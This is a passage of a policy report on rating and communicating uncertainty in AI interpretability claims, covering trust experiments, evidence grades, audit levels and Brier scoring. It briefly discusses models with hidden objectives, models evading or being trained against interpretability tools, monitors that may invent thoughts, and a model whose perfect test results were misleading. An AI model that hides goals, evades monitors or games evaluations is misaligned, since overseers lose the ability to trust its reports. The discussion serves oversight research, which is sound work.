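Those confidence levels aren't strictly probabilities, but the researchers treated them as such because analysts often appear to use them that way. Their example is the 2017 US intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. It included a scale of probability terms, but its key judgements used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had only "moderate confidence". A member of Congress could not tell from these labels whether the NSA thought the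 claim less likely or the evidence weaker.

The tournament is a limited guide to what developers should write. The volunteers always gave numbers, so the study doesn't show how well they would have forecast in words. Its questions also had clear answers, which came an average of 76 days after the forecast. A developer's prediction that it will match outside jailbreak hunters by a certain date closely resembles those questions, but an explanation of why a model refuses a request may never be shown to be right or wrong. If it never is, nobody can show that the developer's "85%" was more informative than "likely".

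### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A developer might still prefer to sound certain, for fear of losing the trust of the public or the regulator. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested how justified that fear is. In four online experiments, 4,249 people read short texts containing a statistic. One text gave the number of unemployed people in the UK as 1,484,000. Some readers saw only that figure, others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and a third group saw the figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

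The researchers reported the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Combining the four experiments, they found these changes compared with readers who saw no uncertainty:

| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
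| A statement that the number could be higher or lower | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range slightly reduced trust in the number and hardly affected trust in its source. The vague statement reduced both more. That statement was only an admission of uncertainty, so the results don't apply to terms such as "likely", which at least indicate a probability.

Some of the mildest wording had no effect because readers didn't register it. They thought "an estimated 116,000" was as certain as "116,000". So when a developer writes "we estimate", most readers probably don't realize that it is unsure. Making the range half or twice as wide also didn't significantly change how uncertain readers thought the number was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. A legislator who reads that an explanation scored "0.86 to 0.94" would have the same problem.

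In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website each saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate. Those who saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but they trusted it and the statisticians just as much. These readers already thought highly of the statisticians, rating their trustworthiness above 5 out of 7. An AI company writing about its own product may start with less trust.

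In the experiment on migration figures, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the number less, but they reacted to the uncertainty like everyone else. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding the range, 10% to 34%, lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26 points. Only the vague statement significantly reduced trust in the source. A second study, in the UK, found much the same for figures on last week's deaths and on the coming week's. Admitting uncertainty did not increase trust in either study.

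### Labels for the quality of evidence

Ranges suit statistics, but much of the uncertainty about a model's internals concerns the quality of the evidence. Readers react more strongly to statements about evidence quality than to ranges. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, showed Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevents COVID-19 infection. In the second of two experiments, the graphic labelled the quality of the evidence as high, labelled it as low or didn't mention it. Average trust in the information was 4.68 out of 7 with the "high" label, 4.07 with the "low" label and 4.48 with no label. The difference between "high" and no label was not statistically significant, so people who were told nothing about the quality of the evidence reacted much as if it were good.

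*The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) describes three experiments that the same researchers ran earlier in the pandemic with 6,489 people in the UK. Participants read a text giving the share of people testing positive for COVID-19 who would die. They trusted the figure less, and were less willing to base decisions on it, if the text rated the evidence as poor. Saying that the quality of the evidence "could be high or could be low" had about the same effect as saying it was low. The last experiment showed the same general pattern, though some of the differences were not statistically significant.

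The reason given for a poor rating made little difference to readers' trust. In the first UK experiment, trust fell by 0.24 (in Cohen's *d*) when the reason was disagreement between experts and by 0.28 when it was a lack of data. The IPCC treats evidence and agreement as separate parts of confidence, and that distinction is still useful to officials. An official can ask the developer for more tests if data are lacking, but if experts disagree, it may be more useful to hear from the dissenters.

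Lower trust is the right response to weak evidence, so these results do not justify hiding that the evidence is weak. But a developer that labels its evidence "low quality" will lose some trust, while a competitor with equally poor evidence and no label will probably lose none. Developers therefore have little reason to adopt such labels voluntarily, and the most candid would lose the most trust. A rule requiring all developers to use the labels would remove that disadvantage.

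### What a study of AI policymakers would have to measure

None of these experiments used claims about AI models, and the ones on trust tested only members of the public. Researchers could use much of the Paris study's design to test how legislators and their staff read such claims. They would ask officials what they believed about a model before showing them the developer's statement, so they could measure how much the statement changed their beliefs. They would also need a comparison group from outside government, and should record trust in the claim separately from trust in the company.

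The harder problem is deciding what counts as a good response. If an official becomes more confident after reading a developer's report, that is an improvement only if the report is right. Researchers could address this by using models with planted secrets, like those in the auditing games described earlier. They might give each official short reports on 20 models, ten of which have a hidden objective, and ask for the probability that each model has one. They could then use Brier scores to compare how accurate officials' judgements were after reading each style of report. An official who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, so a style with a higher (worse) average would be harmful.

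The reports should also vary in other ways that could affect the answers:

- **Who is speaking.** The same finding could come from the developer or from an independent evaluator.
- **How much is at stake.** Students in an experiment by Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, gave lower probabilities for a hurricane than for snow flurries when a forecast called each "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Officials might discount warnings of an AI catastrophe in the same way.
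- **Who helps.** Some officials could answer alone and others after talking to an adviser, as they often would at work.

Finding enough participants would be difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15, the size of the effect that a numerical range had on trust in a number, researchers would need about 700 people in each group. The US Congress has only 535 voting members. Detecting an effect of 0.55 would take about 50 people per group, which is more realistic, especially if congressional staff took part. Researchers would need even fewer people if they showed each official several reports in different styles, because they could then compare the same person's answers across styles.

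## What a shared vocabulary for interpretability would have to specify

No government or standards body appears to have adopted a scale for rating claims about what happens inside an AI model. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still called the lack of standardised evaluation a persistent challenge for the field. Engineers and AI researchers have scales for related things, such as how ready a technology is for use, and a few researchers have sketched parts of a scale for interpretability. On most of these scales, a false explanation could get the same rating as a true one.

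### Existing scales and what they measure

NASA's technology readiness levels run from 1, for basic research, to 9, for a system proven in its working environment. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) tested sixteen language-processing tools on US aviation maintenance records and rated them at levels 1 and 2 because they were so inaccurate.

These levels measure how close a tool is to routine use. A probe that detects dangerous requests could reach level 9 as an alarm even if nobody knew whether the model uses the information the probe picks up. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) found that the usual adaptation of the levels to AI lacks AI-specific criteria. It merges three readiness scales into a nine-level scale that limits a project's rating if, for example, its data are poor. The new scale still rates readiness, and a tool can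 be ready for use without anyone being able to explain it.

MM4XAI-AE, a maturity model for explainable AI, seems closer to what policymakers need. *A Maturity Model for Practical Explainability in Artificial Intelligence-Based Applications* (Muñoz-Ordóñez, Cobos et al., 2025) defines 23 yes-or-no indicators worth 100 points in total, and an application with at least 60 points reaches the highest of four levels. Four experts tried the model on 13 applications, working from published papers because they couldn't question the developers. Four applications reached the top level.

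None of the 23 indicators tests whether an explanation matches what the model computes. One of them awards ten points for identifying bias and recommends SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a decision. But *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) points out that people can manipulate SHAP so that it credits harmless inputs when the decision depended on sensitive ones. A developer could therefore earn points for a misleading explanation.

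Adding up points also lets strengths in one area hide weaknesses in another. A system for predicting machine failures reached the top level with 72.53 points, even though it failed the indicators on identifying bias and assessing its ethical responsibility. A single total would also merge two questions that Ward separates in *Interpretability evaluation*, a University of York guide: whether an explanation satisfies the people who receive it, and whether it is faithful to the model.

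In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger ranked, in eight stages, the problems that interpretability research would have to solve. The stages depend on how much of the model researchers can understand, whether the model acts to evade their tools, and whether the tools still work when developers train the model to look good on them.

| What researchers can do | For some parts of a model | For a whole model that isn't evading the tools | For a whole model that is |
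|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the finished model | Stage 1 | Stage 4 | Stage 7 |
| Explain how training produced it | Stage 2 | Stage 5 | Stage 7 |
| Train against the tools without making them unreliable | Stage 3 | Stage 6 | Stage 8 |

Hubinger expects researchers to solve pieces of several stages in various orders rather than complete the stages one at a time. The list is still useful for sorting claims. "This model has no hidden goal" is a claim about the whole model and needs much stronger tools than "this direction affects refusal," which is about one part. The middle column also presents a problem, because tools that work only on models that aren't evading them can't establish that a model isn't evading them. A developer therefore wouldn't know whether it could rely on the result.

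Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, come closest to rating individual findings. They sketch grades from A to E for the claim that a circuit is minimal, meaning that it has no unnecessary parts. They also built a simple tool that uses a language model to check a written explanation for ten kinds of evidence. Their toy example passed eight checks and failed two, because nobody had repeated the analysis from different random starting points or explored what happened when two parts were equally good candidates for removal. Lan and colleagues offer the grades and the tool for debate, not as a finished standard.

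Barez and colleagues propose measuring five things: whether a method identifies the right components, how much of the behaviour they account for, whether the result is stable, whether the components cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. The two proposals share three authors, so their similarity is weaker evidence of consensus than it may seem. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a standard format for companies to report what they know about their models' internals. ARI's *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025) doesn't specify what the format should contain.

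### What a rated claim should include

A rating has to apply to a falsifiable claim about a particular version of a model. "Deleting this direction stops most refusals in version 3.1" qualifies, but "We understand refusal" does not, because it is hard to think of a result that would contradict it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make falsifiability part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues recommend a protocol in which researchers name the model, the layers and the behaviour, and say what would count as success, before they apply their method.

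The claim also needs to list the conditions it covers, because findings often fail when those conditions change slightly. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, describes several examples. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that handled one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When they changed the format of the task slightly, those components performed worse. Other researchers thought they had found what a neuron in BERT responds to, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences. An official can't tell which uses of the model a claim applies to unless the developer lists the languages, topics and types of prompt it tested.

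The vocabulary would also have to specify the kind of evidence. At a minimum, the developer should say whether it only observed the model or also changed something inside it. If it changed something, it could report three scores that Barez and colleagues define. Suppose a model normally refuses 80 of 100 dangerous requests, and a developer thinks it has found the components responsible.

- **Necessity** is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the developer disables those components. If refusals fall from 80 to 20, necessity is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75.
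- **Sufficiency** is the share that remains when the developer disables everything else. If the model still refuses 40 requests, sufficiency is 40/80, or 0.5.
- **Specificity** compares the effect on refusal with the effects on other behaviour. Suppose disabling the components lowers the refusal rate by 60 percentage points, but also lowers accuracy in arithmetic by 30 and in translation by 10. Specificity is then 60/(60 + 30 + 10), or 0.6.

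These components clearly matter for refusal, but they can't produce all of it alone, and they also affect other behaviours. The developer could have raised the specificity score to 0.67 by not testing translation, since testing another behaviour can lower the score but never raise it. A rated claim should therefore list the other behaviours the developer tested.

Coverage, the share of the behaviour that an explanation accounts for, is also easy to inflate. Barez and colleagues measure it as the share of prompts on which changing the components has at least a minimum effect. If disabling them lowers the chance of refusal by 50 points or more on 30 of 100 prompts, and by 10 points or more on 85, the developer could report either 30% or 85% coverage. Barez and colleagues concede that such thresholds may have no theoretical basis, so the developer should state which one it used.

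Coverage matters for labels too. ARI describes a dictionary entry in a sparse autoencoder that researchers had labelled "word starts with the letter S". It was active on words such as "stream", "send" and "store", but very often inactive on "short". The label was a reasonable summary, but anyone relying on it to find every word beginning with S would have missed some.

Independent replication may be the hardest part to supply. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about the same system. Mahale applied one circuit-finding approach to one model and one task but varied seven choices in the analysis, using only options from published work. Fixed rules then turned each circuit into the kind of statement the EU's AI Act requires in the technical documentation for high-risk systems.

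The median overlap between two of the circuits was 4%, which is what two circuits with 26 parts each would have if they shared only two parts. Mahale then standardised the most influential choice, the measure of success, but the statements still flipped at a rate of 59.4%. The study doesn't show whether other models and tasks would give such unstable results. But it does suggest that a finding should count as "replicated" only if a second team makes its own reasonable choices and reaches the same conclusion, rather than just rerunning the developer's code.

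Lan and colleagues describe a disagreement that peer review didn't settle. Two published papers gave contradictory accounts of the mechanism behind the same behaviour. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too different for anyone to compare the results directly.

Finally, the developer should state which decisions the evidence can support. An explanation that holds for most prompts may be good enough to help investigators choose which transcripts to read first, but it would be a poor reason to remove a safeguard, because the exceptions could be the dangerous cases. Otherwise, an official has to guess which decisions a "medium" rating is enough for.

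### Keeping the method apart from the finding

A well-tested method can produce a weak finding. Activation patching is one of the field's most established methods, but a researcher who used it on only 20 similar prompts could learn almost nothing about how the model behaves elsewhere. A new and error-prone method can also produce a finding that holds up. For example, training data confirmed what natural language autoencoders had suggested about Claude Opus 4.6's habit of answering in the wrong language.

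A maturity level would describe how researchers had tested a method on earlier problems, and a separate rating would describe the evidence for a particular finding. Lan and colleagues suggest that a method should first recover mechanisms that researchers already know. InterpBench, a collection for this purpose, contains 86 partly artificial models with known circuits. A method might start at the lowest level when it has worked only on examples its inventors chose, and move up as it passes tests on untrained networks, recovers known circuits and finds secrets planted in models. It would reach the top level only when researchers knew how often it gives wrong answers on models similar to the one in question.

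*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None meets all three standards. Probing does best on reproducibility, a standard that sparse autoencoders fail, and gets only a "maybe" on the other two.

### Where the comparison with the IPCC breaks down

The IPCC treats knowledge of a mechanism as one kind of evidence among several. It can be sure from measurements alone that the planet is warming, even if it is unsure how clouds will respond. In interpretability, the mechanism is the finding, so a developer that claims to understand how its model refuses requests can't cite that understanding as evidence. It needs other evidence, such as the effects of interventions, correct predictions about new prompts or a cause it can trace in the training data. A probe, an autoencoder and a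 written description that all use the same activations may share the same error, so they may not be independent lines of evidence.

The IPCC's ratings of agreement also depend on many experts having studied a question and published their results. A finding about a commercial model may come from a single team, and much of the evidence may be private. If only six people have seen the evidence, "high agreement" would mean very little. It would be better to leave agreement unrated and say how many outsiders have examined the evidence.

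The IPCC can spend years on a report because the physics of the climate won't change in that time. AI developers replace their models within months, so a model may be out of use before anyone has replicated a finding about it. A rating should therefore lapse when the developer changes the weights, unless a set of tests named in advance gives similar results on the new version.

Another difference from climate science is that training can make the tools used to study a model unreliable. If a developer uses an interpretability tool during training and rewards the model for a good reading, the model may learn to produce good readings without changing in the way the developer wanted. This is why Hubinger gave separate stages to tools that stay reliable under training. A developer making a rated claim should therefore disclose whether it has trained the model, directly or indirectly, on the tool's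 output.

Lan and colleagues argue that work on standards can begin now. Particular techniques will come and go, they say, but general approaches such as patching and steering will probably last, and early drafts would at least expose disagreements. They also say that nobody should trust an audit system before researchers have tested and refined it. This caution applies mainly to grades. Developers can state which model they tested, which prompts they used and what they changed before the science matures.

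### One vague claim, rewritten

Suppose a developer writes, "We understand why our model refuses dangerous requests." The developer might rewrite that sentence as the rated statement below, in which the model and figures are invented.

> In version 3.1 of Model M, one direction in the activations strongly affects whether the model refuses dangerous requests in English. Removing it stopped 82% of refusals in a test of 2,000 requests (medium evidence, replicated by one outside team). We did not test jailbreaks, and we don't know how the model recognises that a request is dangerous. We think there is an 80% chance that removing the direction will also stop at least 70% of refusals on 500 new requests, which an outside evaluator will write by 1 March 2027. The finding supports checking this direction whenever we fine-tune the model, but not relaxing any other safeguard.

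The developer could put the remaining details in a table:

| Part of the claim | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model M, version 3.1. The rating lapses if the weights change |
| Conditions | Single requests in English about weapons and cyberattacks |
| Kind of evidence | Intervention. Removing a random direction of the same size stopped 3% of refusals |
| Side effects | Accuracy fell by 2 points in arithmetic and by 1 point in translation |
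| Coverage | 82% of refusals stopped, 18% unexplained |
| Replication | One outside team, with its own prompts and settings, stopped 76% of refusals |
| Agreement | Not rated. Nine people outside the company have seen the evidence |
| Maturity of the method | Passed tests on untrained networks. Found the planted mechanism in 9 of 10 test models |
| Use in training | The developer has not trained the model on readings from this direction |

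The new statement claims much less than the original. The developer no longer says it knows *why* the model refuses, and it admits that it hasn't tested jailbreaks, which may be the most important thing for an official to know. That admission should be in the main text, where readers will see it.

"Medium evidence" would need a published definition. For example, evidence might count as medium if the developer changed something in the model, compared the result with a suitable control, and had one outside team replicate it. A second replication and a successful test on jailbreaks might raise the rating to "robust". Reviewers could then disagree about a particular step, as they can with the GRADE system for rating medical evidence, instead of arguing about whether the developer understands its model.

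### Four ways to express the rating

The vocabulary could pair words with numbers, as in "likely (66–85%)". Many officials will skim a report and remember only the word, while their advisers can use the number. The reader experiments described earlier also favour this format. But somebody still has to come up with a defensible number.

Using numbers alone would avoid both mistranslated words and coarse categories. Numbers work well for predictions that can be checked by a certain date, but less well for explanations, where an exact figure would suggest more precision than the research has.

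Evidence grades avoid that problem because they describe what researchers have done, and it is easier to check whether somebody ran an experiment than how confident they ought to be in the result. Some indirect evidence suggests that people could also assign these grades more consistently. The seven language models that scored claims for Joshi and colleagues agreed moderately well on the level of the method (an alpha of 0.66), but their agreement was close to chance (0.11) when they rated their confidence in their own scores from 1 to 5. The comparison is imperfect because the models were rating confidence in their scoring, not in the researchers' findings, and because the original annotator gave nearly all its scores a confidence rating of 4 or 5, which left little variation to agree about.

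The most radical option is to stop rating understanding and rate only how well tools perform. Nanda, Smith and colleagues already measure their progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the safety problems they care about. A developer would report how many attacks a monitor catches, how often it raises a false alarm and whether a simpler tool does better. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, which a regulator could not have learned from reading only that the autoencoder had found "a feature for harmful intent".

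Hendrycks and Hiscott make the strongest argument for abandoning ratings of mechanistic understanding. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists study without following individual molecules. In both, countless parts interact weakly, and the overall pattern matters more than any single part. A large model's weights also fill terabytes, but a person can keep only a short explanation in mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture everything the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. Any explanation short enough to understand must therefore leave out many rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

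They also wrote that after more than a decade of research, the field's returns "have been roughly nonexistent". They prefer representation engineering, in which researchers study patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Researchers can do this without knowing how the individual parts produce the trait.

Kästner and Crook defended the opposite view in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They argue that safety requires knowing how a trained system works as a whole, and that explaining it piece by piece doesn't provide this. They propose coordinating several methods of discovery, as life scientists do. The comparison with weather doesn't settle the question, because living things are complex systems too and biologists have still found mechanisms in them.

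More recent results also weaken the claim that the field has achieved almost nothing. For example, researchers used a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to show that its perfect test results were misleading. Their method for finding and using that direction was much closer to representation engineering than to full reverse-engineering, so the result supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice on how to look inside models, even though it counts against their pessimism about doing so.

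Their point about rare cases is a good reason to report coverage and conditions, but not to reject every rating. A claim about one direction in one version of a model doesn't have to summarize the whole model in a paragraph. ARI takes a similar middle position. It regards mechanistic methods as precise but impractical and representation methods as practical but imprecise, and recommends using both as partial evidence.

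Rating only performance also has a drawback. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the DeepMind team's approach, argues that a field which measures both understanding and performance will end up pursuing only performance. It gives natural language autoencoders as an example. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and the tool may invent the thoughts that the developer wants to monitor. The critique's conclusion that researchers must choose one goal or the other seems too strict, since a developer can publish a monitor's error rate and separately admit that it can't explain how the monitor works. But a good score on known attacks is only limited evidence that the monitor will catch an unfamiliar one, and an explanation of how it works could provide more.

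These formats suit different kinds of claim, so a vocabulary can use more than one. Error rates are best for tools, evidence grades for explanations, and numbers for predictions. Words such as "likely" are the easiest to leave out.

### Who should assign the ratings

Developers know the most about their models but also gain the most from a high rating. ARI suggests tax credits or preference in government purchasing for models whose developers can demonstrate that they understand them. Sengupta and colleagues expect insurers, certifiers and buyers to use interpretability evidence too. All of these uses would give developers a financial reason to exaggerate how well they understand their models. Sengupta and colleagues also warn that "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny, could give auditors false confidence.

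Raters who see only the developer's report can't do much about this. The checking tool Lan and colleagues tried looks for evidence in the written explanation, so a developer could learn to include the right phrases. Similarly, the experts who tested MM4XAI-AE had to assume that the published papers described the development process adequately. Outside raters would need to run at least some of the experiments themselves, on prompts the developer hasn't seen.

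Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports on the launch of AVERI, which promotes outside audits of leading AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper published alongside the launch, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". Higher levels justify more confidence in an audit's findings. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, in which outsiders do some testing with limited access. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

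These levels rate the audit, not the model, so a report could give them alongside an evidence grade. An official who read "medium evidence, confirmed in a level 1 audit" would know that the auditors had seen relatively little.

Auditors need funding, and its source can bias their ratings. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, and its donors include employees of leading AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, said those donors want more accountability. That may well be right, and a donation from an employee is different from a payment by the employer, but if such an institute rated their companies' claims, it should disclose the donations with each rating. Letting developers choose and pay their own raters would be riskier still, because a rater known for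 low grades would lose customers. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the raters.

Lan and colleagues point out that academics also gain little prestige from replications or negative results. They propose a public platform where researchers would get credit for such work, including corrections too small for a paper. The platform could help researchers check published findings, but outsiders would still need access to commercial models to check claims about them.

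### Scoring the predictions

Developers would have a stronger reason to state their confidence honestly if someone later compared it with the results. The Brier score allows this for any prediction with a clear outcome. Suppose a developer makes ten predictions, each with 90% confidence, and seven come true. It scores 0.1², or 0.01, for each success and 0.9², or 0.81, for each failure:

(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25

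Someone who knew nothing and always answered 50% would also have scored 0.25. With the same seven successes, the developer would have done better by stating 70%:

| Stated confidence | Predictions that came true | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 of 10 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 7 of 10 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 7 of 10 | 0.21 |
| 50% | Any number | 0.25 |

The same scoring method also gives the developer a reason to state its real confidence in advance. If it privately thinks each prediction has a 70% chance of coming true, its expected score is 0.21 if it says 70% and 0.25, which is worse, if it says 90%.

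Ten predictions are too few to firmly judge whether a developer's confidence estimates are accurate. Even if its 90% estimates were exactly right and the outcomes were independent, there would be about a 7% chance that seven or fewer of the ten predictions came true. If only 70 out of 100 such predictions came true, bad luck would no longer plausibly explain the result.

A developer could also improve its score by predicting only things that are almost certain. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of routine attacks. Always predicting a catch with 95% confidence would score about 0.048, so a developer that scores 0.06 on the same attacks has done worse than this simple rule, even though 0.06 looks excellent. Scores are therefore most useful next to such a baseline, and an outsider should choose what the developer predicts.

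Explanations should lead to predictions that can be checked on a set date, even though the explanations themselves can't be. A developer could state the probability that an outside team will replicate its finding, that an intervention will work on new prompts, or that the same mechanism will be present in the next version of the model. Whoever scores these predictions should publish all of them, so that developers can't quietly drop the ones that fail.

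Barez and colleagues suggest another test, of whether an explanation helps its readers. Researchers give one group the explanation and ask it to predict how the model will respond to new inputs, then ask a second group to make the same predictions without the explanation. If the first group is right 74% of the time and the second 71%, the explanation has added three percentage points of accuracy. Such studies are slow and expensive. They also warn that an explanation that makes sense to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in other fields. To find out whether an explanation helps policymakers, researchers would have to test it on policymakers or their advisers.
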